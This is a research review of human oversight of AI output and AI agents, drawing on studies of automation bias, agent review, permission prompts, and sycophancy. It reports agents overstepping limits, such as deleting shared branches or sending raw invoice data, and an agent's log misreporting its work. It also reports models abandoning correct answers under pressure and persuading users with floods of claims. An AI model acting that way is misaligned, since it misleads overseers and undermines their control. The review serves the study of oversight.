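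|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two opposed arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

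The fullest displays helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Selected evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that improved judgements in one case without making them worse in the other. People still had to decide what the quotations proved, and a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

In the debate condition, people read one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they learned nothing useful from it. This was a weak test of debate. Nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, and the display contained twice as much text as any other, so many people may have stopped reading.

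The benefit of evidence did not last. In a later round, people from the same pool working without help were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%, through practice or perhaps because weaker checkers had dropped out. On the difficult sentences, evidence alone made no significant difference, and the display with the verdict and confidence made people less accurate overall. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore need replacing once they know the job.

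Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3% accuracy, by letting the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and giving the other 280 to several people, who were shown evidence and decided by majority vote. But only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in those 280 sentences, so more than half were in sentences that no person would have reviewed. Sending people only the doubtful cases makes good use of their time, but it gives them no chance to challenge the AI's confident mistakes.

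### Two candidate answers, or smaller questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to repeat this success on a wider range of problems, including science questions, long reading passages and conversations in which someone might be lying. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and the reviewers were members of the public. On 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low, people answered 28.4% correctly without help. When they saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they answered 38.3% correctly, about the same as the AI alone (37.7%).

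About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI had got right, where people gained 17.4 percentage points. Where it was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, though with so few questions a small real benefit is possible. People tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct, although having two answers should in principle have made them compare the two. When one system lists two answers in order of preference, the reader can still see which one it ranks higher.

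The other method divided each question into about nine parts. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI assembled the final answer. People's gains no longer depended on whether the AI had been right about the whole question. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people not seeing the AI's answers. That explanation is uncertain, because elsewhere they describe a screen that showed people the AI's proposed answers to the parts.

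Dividing the question raised accuracy by 25 points on reading passages and by 10 on factual searches, but it did not raise accuracy on deception tasks, and it lowered accuracy by 42 points on one set of advanced science questions. Each figure rests on only about 10 to 20 questions. In the deception tasks, the AI divided the subject of the conversation, such as gardening, into smaller questions and left out whether anyone was behaving suspiciously. This is a serious flaw, because a person who answers only the questions an AI selects cannot notice that it has left out the important one.

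### Written reasons and required corrections

Employers can easily require people to write a response, but the evidence that this helps is poor. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring a brand. Without any warning, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations it steered them towards. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the writing may have weakened the warning or made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped. The paper also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which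 none of three forcing designs reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations.

The wording of a question may affect whether people accept flawed AI work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for several writing tasks. People who had to identify the assumptions behind the plan accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who had to say what would happen if a step changed. But neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, and answering both kinds was no better than answering one. People rated the less effective questions as more helpful. The advantage of the assumptions questions is itself doubtful, because a second analysis in the paper suggests the opposite, possibly because of a coding error.

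A stricter approach is to require reviewers to supply the right answer when they reject the AI's. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. For each table, they marked the AI's figure as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

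Those people flagged fewer figures, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work therefore seems to have made people less willing to object without making them better or worse judges. The abstract of the published version of *Bias in the Loop* mentions the missed errors but not the fall in false alarms, which makes the rule look more harmful than it was. Errors were also unusually common in the test, where four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. In ordinary work, where most outputs are right, fewer false alarms would matter more.

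Where a missed error would be serious, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the figures and another correct them. By the same reasoning, an employer who wants written reasons should ask for them whether reviewers accept or reject the output. If reviewers have to justify only their objections, accepting becomes the easy choice.

### Teachers who could see the right mark

The designs so far assume that people will act on the evidence once they look at it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, PNAS Nexus) tested that assumption on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, so the student had been marked too harshly, while others saw one with a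 single correct answer, for which the fair mark was 2. The researchers told half the teachers that the mark came from a colleague and half that it came from an AI, then asked each teacher what mark they would give.

With the harsh mark, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark when they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 0.3 points further away when they believed an AI had. This is the 22% larger gap that the study is known for. With the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference, although the estimate is imprecise. Because teachers had the list, they didn't need to do the checking themselves, so the extra 0.3 points probably reflects deference to the source rather than a failure to see the error.

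It is less clear why teachers deferred. Goulas and colleagues attribute it mainly to teachers' belief that the AI was able and responsible. But they report that in both versions teachers rated the AI as less able than a human marker, which is hard to reconcile with this. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

The teachers' marks were also well short of the fair mark when they thought a colleague had chosen the 5. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for marking differently, but much of the gap could be anchoring on the number they were shown. If so, relabelling the AI or lowering trust in it would address the smaller part of the problem. Showing the list before the suggested mark might do more, though the experiment did not test this. The DeepMind results are consistent with this idea, since evidence helped people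 when shown alone but did not protect them when a verdict came with it.

### Holding the reviewer accountable

Accountability is meant to give people a reason to check. In the simulated cockpit, Skitka's group found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Newer experiments have used money instead, with mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no difference. The sum was small and most people had little chance of winning it.

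In one 863-person experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by 11 when something was. People with advice were also about 30 points less likely to decline to answer, with or without stakes. This is a serious loss for an overseer, because "I don't know" is often the correct response and the one that sends a case to someone better qualified.

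Being paid for accuracy is different from having to explain a decision to a colleague, so these results do not refute the older one. They suggest that an employer should specify what reviewers are accountable for. Reviewers will learn to object to everything if managers question them only after a missed error, and to approve everything if the only questions are about delays.

### What the redesigns cost

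The most obvious drawback is that these steps take time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 outputs adds 50 minutes, and answering before seeing the AI's output can mean doing the whole job twice. An employer could limit these steps to outputs where an error would do serious harm, or to a random sample, which would also include cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

Repetition is another problem. Reviewers who write a reason for every decision may soon type "looks fine" each time, leaving a record of careful oversight that never happened. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people assign to language models, cites findings that forcing functions can worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue among physicians. Most of the experiments here lasted an hour or less, too short for such habits to develop. In the longer DeepMind study, the value of the best display disappeared.

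### When training and design need each other

A redesigned task can only bring out knowledge that people already have. In the meal experiment, people with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the questions the AI got wrong, so even a perfect forcing design would probably have left about half of those errors in place. The limit is clearer in the emissions experiment, where people caught 82% of the misspelled figures but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. One of the AI's correct figures looked wrong to anyone who did not know those rules, and only 21% of people accepted it. An hour's teaching about the rules might have helped where a longer pause would not have.

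The Greek teachers, by contrast, had all the information they needed. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the researchers are now developing a training programme for teachers. "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the three researchers, told the school. The programme is meant to show teachers how and when their judgement is likely to fail and to build the habit of pushing back. Hiding the suggested mark until teachers have chosen their own would be cheaper, and a trial could compare the two approaches.

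An employer can find out which problem it has by giving reviewers a sample of outputs with known errors, some with the AI's conclusion visible and some with only the source material. If reviewers find the errors only when the conclusion is hidden, the task needs changing. If they miss them either way, they need training, or the work needs a different reviewer. Reviewers often can't tell which problem they have. Yang and Ma (2026) point out in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* that forcing functions assume people know when a question is beyond their competence, and that people are least likely to know this in fields close to their own. They propose an AI that adjusts its warnings to a profile of the user's expertise, but have tested only whether the models follow the profile, not whether it helps people.

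## Reviewing the work of AI agents

In most of the experiments so far, people judged one answer at a time. An AI agent carries out a task through many steps, such as reading files, writing code and sending messages. Its overseer has to judge a chain of decisions, most of which the agent made without asking. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

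### What changes when the task is long

Agents fill gaps in their instructions with assumptions that the overseer may never see. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed. Only two of the 12 noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Checking only the arithmetic might not have revealed either problem.

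The agent's account of its work can also mislead. In another task, the agent reported in its log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed this, although the cart held only two.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, adapted from the company's incident log, of agents attempting actions that are hard to undo. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), issued a command to delete branches from the shared copy, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another, told to cancel a job, tried to delete the one with the most similar name.

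A user who approves an agent's steps one at a time can miss harm that builds up across steps that look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both fine, and only the file's history shows that the user should refuse.

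Using several agents makes that history harder to follow. When one agent hands work to another, the second receives it as if the user had asked for it, so a job that no person requested can look authorised.

### One coding task from instruction to approval

An overseer can challenge an agent well before it finishes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned the work with it, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result.

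Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that totals each member's bill by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code also ignores refunds. This fault comes from a real experiment in which people reviewed the finished code, but the other stages in the table are invented.

| Stage | Possible challenge | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
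| Setting limits | Refuse access to live accounts | Sample data is enough for the task |
| Plan | Ask why the plan skips refunds | The brief says that refunds reduce the bill |
| Work in progress | Pause the agent and ask why it is editing a payment file | The file is not in the agreed plan |
| Finished code | Send the code back | A £40 charge with a £40 refund gives a total of £40 instead of zero |
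| Request to update live accounts | Withhold approval | Nobody has a backup or a list of the balances that will change |

An agent's work is easiest to challenge at the planning stage, before there is any code to read. But a sound plan can still lead to faulty code, and several of the developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. They took three other shortcuts: treating passed tests as proof, skimming the output, and trusting the agent on subjects they did not know. Some gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the results agreed, although two models can make the same mistake.

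Few interviewees watched their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the interviewees assigned small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and agents now take on much longer tasks, so not watching them work may be riskier than it was.

### Checks that could not expose the error

The billing fault comes from Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, who gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a silent defect, which the supplied tests did not detect, and in two it visibly failed those tests. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight:

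- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work, measured by their ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what they can be seen doing to check it, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

There was plenty of behavioural oversight. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome, people did some checking beyond the supplied tests. Yet they fixed only 28 of the defects (39%). The other 43 got through at different points:

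| How far the checking went | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Supplied tests only | 6 |
| General checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| A specific test, but of something unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| A test that exposed the defect, but the person misread the result | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, people never tested a specific risk. People recognised the defect in only four of the 43, so reluctance to object can explain very few of them, and a course in assertiveness would have done little for this group.

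People's confidence did not indicate whether they had found the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. When they found it, they rated themselves as more thorough and spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 when they missed it). But fixing a defect takes time, and finding one probably makes people feel thorough, so a manager could not necessarily use either measure to predict that a reviewer was about to miss something.

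Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents showed no similar relationship to the share fixed, although a sample of 36 could easily miss a modest one.

People also improved from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They did extra checks about as often as before, but were better at recognising what the results meant. This fits the earlier evidence that people learn from finding out what they missed. But everyone received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice alone.

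A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

The study's overall success rate of 39% also depends on which defects the researchers chose, because the defects varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The study reports no false-alarm rate, so the results cannot show whether the successful reviewers also "corrected" code that was right.

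### Summaries that make people more confident

A better summary of the agent's work might direct people who do not know where to look. In their second study, again with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary for finished web searches: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to evidence, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the output was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification.

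People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process most. People using the specification also judged correct outputs most accurately, so it did not simply make them suspicious. But the tasks differed between designs, which may explain some of the difference.

The third study compared the ordinary display with an improved specification linked to the full record of the agent's steps. Another 12 people each judged four outputs with each version, and half of the outputs were wrong. When people correctly identified a wrong output, they took about 230 seconds with the improved specification and 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77% with the improved specification and 73% with the ordinary display, a difference of two judgements out of 48 with each.

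That small gain came from rejecting fewer correct outputs, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display, but wrongly rejected two correct outputs with the old display and none with the new one. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong output rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 with the new display.

All these estimates are imprecise because the study had so few participants, and the new display might help or harm accuracy in a larger trial. The display's green ticks are a plausible cause of the rise in misplaced confidence. They appeared beside each requirement listed as met in the agent's record, even when the record was wrong, and an overseer could easily mistake them for the result of an independent check.

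### What approval rates show

Many agents ask permission before they act, and frequent requests can cause *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

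Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show that users defer to the agent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%. Someone who rejected 30 requests at random would also approve 97%, but would stop only about one of the dangerous requests on average.

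To see how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

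The human reviewers would have added little to the automated check. Of the 116 commands that it let through, they caught six.

These figures probably overstate how careless developers are at work, because the testers weren't risking their own code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, and the study doesn't report how often people raised false alarms. In an earlier evaluation, the automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Still, these limitations are unlikely to account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. Anthropic has made the automated check the default on most of its plans, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

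People who approve almost everything have not necessarily stopped overseeing the agent. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command, or because they change their minds about what they want. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

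This looks like a change from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption rates therefore have the same weakness as approval rates.

### Better prompts and standing rules

People make better decisions when a prompt contains the evidence they need. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. The table includes a rough d′ calculated from the group totals.

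| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and the full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33 seconds |

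In the invoice example, the last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The user had to decide whether that broke the rule. People given more information were somewhat more inclined to refuse, but they were also better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Both of those prompts took at least twice as long as the short description, so an employer could not realistically use them for every action.

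Standing rules reduce the number of prompts, but people may not use them to decide anything in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually let through about 40% of those seven. People who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data let through about 60%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually approved the action when asked. The study counted the seven actions as overreach whether or not people wanted them, so some people may have been happy to allow them.

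### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems get worse over time. Their argument has four premises:

1. Good oversight takes attention and skill in the task.
2. Prolonged use of AI systems weakens both.
3. Current agents add to the damage by producing more material than people can follow and by asking for constant approvals.
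4. Developers may train new models on those approvals, which would reward agents for work that tired people accept.

They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that developers should treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of agents.

The first premise is well supported. For instance, skilled programmers were better at finding silent defects. The third also has good support, since changing only what a prompt displayed made a large difference to what people approved.

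The second premise claims both that attention fades within a session and that skill declines over the long term. Attention does seem to fade within a session, as the planted commands showed. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from people's own accounts and from studies of other kinds of AI and automation, such as one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays with a language model. No study cited here measured people's ability to find errors before and after months of overseeing agents. The rise in interruptions among experienced users gives some reason to doubt a general decline, although careless users may have left.

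The fourth premise describes what Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop, but they do not show that it has happened. A developer could weaken the loop by checking approvals against planted errors or later audits before using those approvals for training.

They reject the objection that people will adapt, because a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions. They accept that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can fix long shifts or targets that reward speed. Their proposals therefore include breaks, rotation and regular practice at doing the task without AI. These are sensible precautions even if the long-term damage turns out to be small, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work for people overseeing agents.

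### What overseers would need to practise

The clearest gap in all these studies is in choosing what to check. A *decisive check* gives a different result if the work is wrong than if it is right. Suppose one in ten billing functions ignores refunds. These functions still pass the supplied example, so a pass leaves the chance of that fault at 10%. A charge with an equal refund must give zero, so passing that test rules the fault out. A decisive check also protects good work, because a reviewer with a vague doubt about refunds can run the test and drop the objection if the function passes.

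Reviewers could practise by writing down, before they see the agent's work, what result would prove it wrong. The other tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* would make good exercises. One function merged overlapping classes in a timetable, and only one person in 12 noticed that it also merged classes that ran back to back. Entering one class that ended at ten and another that started at ten exposes the error. Another function dropped people who attended more than one class. Testing it with a single member who had two bookings would have exposed this. In both cases the reviewer had to find a requirement that the supplied example did not test.

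The same habit works outside programming. Before reading an agent's answer about the aquarium passes, an overseer could decide to reject it unless every price came from the aquarium's own website. The overseer would then immediately reject an answer that used an estimated youth price, however reasonable the rest of the process looked. Asking the agent to double-check its work is a poor substitute, because the agent may repeat the assumption that caused the error.

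Overseers would also need to practise recognising irreversible steps and stopping before them, even when everything has gone well. Before a deletion, they could ask for an exact list of what will be deleted and confirm that somebody can restore it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, so stopping at each would take far less time than approving every action. That estimate relies on an AI model's judgement of single actions, but an action's danger can depend on earlier ones. For example, sending the auditor a file is irreversible, but stopping first helps only if the overseer asks what the file contains and where it came from.

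## How AI systems respond when challenged

An overseer who doubts an AI's answer will often question the AI first, because a question takes seconds and searching the records may take an hour. But the reply is poor evidence of whether the original answer was right, because the AI may correct a real error, drop a correct answer to agree with the overseer (*sycophancy*), or defend a wrong answer persuasively.

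Suppose a shop assistant asks an AI what a coat cost before a 20% discount, given that it now sells for £80. The correct answer is £100, but it is easy to add 20% to £80 and get £96 instead. Whatever the AI answers, the shop assistant replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If the AI had answered £96, it might apologise, divide £80 by 0.8 and give £100, or it might keep to £96 and claim that adding 20% reverses a 20% discount. If it had answered £100, it might apologise just as politely, add 20% to £80 and give £96.

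An assistant who can't do the sum sees an apology and a new price in both of the first two cases. In the third, they see a confident explanation, as they would if the AI were defending £100. Taking 20% off £96 gives £76.80 instead of £80, so £96 is wrong.

### How often models change right and wrong answers

In 2023 the FlipFlop experiment found that asking "Are you sure?" often made language models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Some later tests counted every change against the model. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the overall sycophancy rate in a 2025 test called SycEval included wrong answers that models corrected after a challenge.

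Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted the two kinds of change separately. They had four models answer 200 maths and reasoning questions, then challenged each answer in two ways. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected |
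|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

Whether a changed answer is likely to be an improvement depends on the model. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed 72 answers from right to wrong and only six from wrong to right, while Gemini 3 Pro changed two from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right. Standing firm was also only weak evidence that an answer was right. Of Gemini's other 191 answers, 167 (87%) were right, slightly more than the 84.5% it started with.

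All three leading companies have since released newer models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from the same companies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Because models sometimes change an answer when simply asked again, they compared each challenge with a rerun without the challenge. On 240 moral scenarios, a user who stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 percentage points, while a mild objection moved them by only 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved more under the objection (22 points) than under the opinion (13), and Opus 5 did not move under either. Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other, so a single sycophancy score is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a particular overseer.

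Six of the models also did an arithmetic task with known answers, in which they tracked two numbers through many rounds of a short program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the arithmetic when challenged. Under four of the six civil wordings of the challenge, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and roughly nine in ten of those replies ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without showing any working, and when the challenge stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one transcript it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new wrong value.

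Visible working is therefore a better sign than an apology, but it can also make a mistake more likely to persist. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a derivation with one corrupted step and presented it as the model's own earlier answer, the model corrected it in 57% of replies to one objection and 38% of replies to another. It abandoned a correct derivation in only 6% and 4% of replies to the same objections. The model distinguished flawed derivations from correct ones well, but it still left about half of the flawed ones uncorrected.

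### When a second answer is worth having

An overseer who always asks "Are you sure?" and takes the second answer will gain on some questions and lose on others. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the formula. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it drops, the change in accuracy is:

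Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Challenging a system raises its accuracy only if its initial accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Lee tested small open models on multiple-choice questions. One of them, Qwen3-4B, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which puts the break-even point at 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, and the challenge raised it by 5.7 points. If a system that was right 98% of the time had the same two rates, taking its second answer would lower accuracy by about 12 points.

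A more accurate system would probably keep a larger share of its right answers when challenged. On easier science questions, Qwen3-4B dropped only 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones. If a system that was right 98% of the time changed its answers at those rates, a challenge would reverse about 35 right answers in 1,000 and correct about 10 of the 20 wrong ones, lowering accuracy by about 2.5 points. Roughly one change in five would still point to a real error, so it would make sense to check those 45 answers, but not to accept the new ones without checking. At GPT-5.2's rates, the changes would not even help identify which answers to check.

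A limit on reply length can also affect whether a model corrects itself. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's replies to 96 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 1,024, the model corrected only 12.3% of its errors, and challenging it slightly lowered its accuracy. An overseer who demands a one-line answer may prevent the recalculation that would have exposed the mistake.

It isn't clear that models are becoming steadily less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's audit scored Claude Opus 5.5 slightly better than Opus 5 (1.60 against 1.77 on a ten-point scale), but the audit measured unprompted praise, agreement and contrition, not whether the models changed their answers when challenged. Researchers also disagree about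 the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a widely held view that models learn sycophancy from training on human approval, but cites evidence that small models abandon about half their answers under a bare challenge before any such training.

### Consultants who met more persuasion

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues observed a different response when management consultants questioned GPT-4. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management. The 72 consultants, all from Boston Consulting Group, tried to validate the model's output while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

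When consultants asked for justification or pointed out inconsistencies, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and analysis to support its recommendation. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept to its conclusion. It answered further questions with a wider mixture of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendliness. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that so much unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement.

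The study has several limits. Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the case had a correct answer. If it had none, the model was not necessarily defending an error when it defended its recommendation. The study also classifies calculations and data comparisons as persuasive tactics, though an honest analyst asked to justify a conclusion would use them too. The conversations show how the model replied, but not how many consultants would have accepted the same recommendation from a plainer reply. Accounts differ on the number of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244, and the figure of 72 may be the subset who tried to validate the output.

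These findings are compatible with the high rates of sycophancy elsewhere. GPT-4 was defending an open-ended recommendation, and many of the consultants asked it to explain itself instead of telling it that it was wrong. A model is more likely to justify its answer when asked to explain it, and to apologise when flatly contradicted. It can also do both, as GPT-4 did when it apologised to the consultants while defending the same conclusion. Lee found something similar in OLMo-2, a small open model that opened 80% of its replies with a concession but gave up only 20% of its right answers.

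### What debaters and fundraisers add

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that AI can persuade. The four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after talking to an AI or a person who argued for it. On a 100-point scale, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The gap was still 4.1 points after the debaters were coached with the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

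The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had little sense of which speakers were misleading them. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

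These experiments don't show how often an AI can talk a trained reviewer out of a correct objection, because the conversations differed from oversight in several ways. A policy opinion can't be marked right or wrong, and giving to charity is not a mistake. The researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas an overseer usually works with a model that is completing a task. The participants had no duty to find errors, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

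They do show that a long reply full of facts can be convincing whether or not the facts are true, and that people can't rely on their impression of the conversation to tell the difference. This complicates Lee's finding that models need room to correct themselves. An overseer can let the AI work at length, then check the one claim the conclusion depends on instead of weighing the whole reply.

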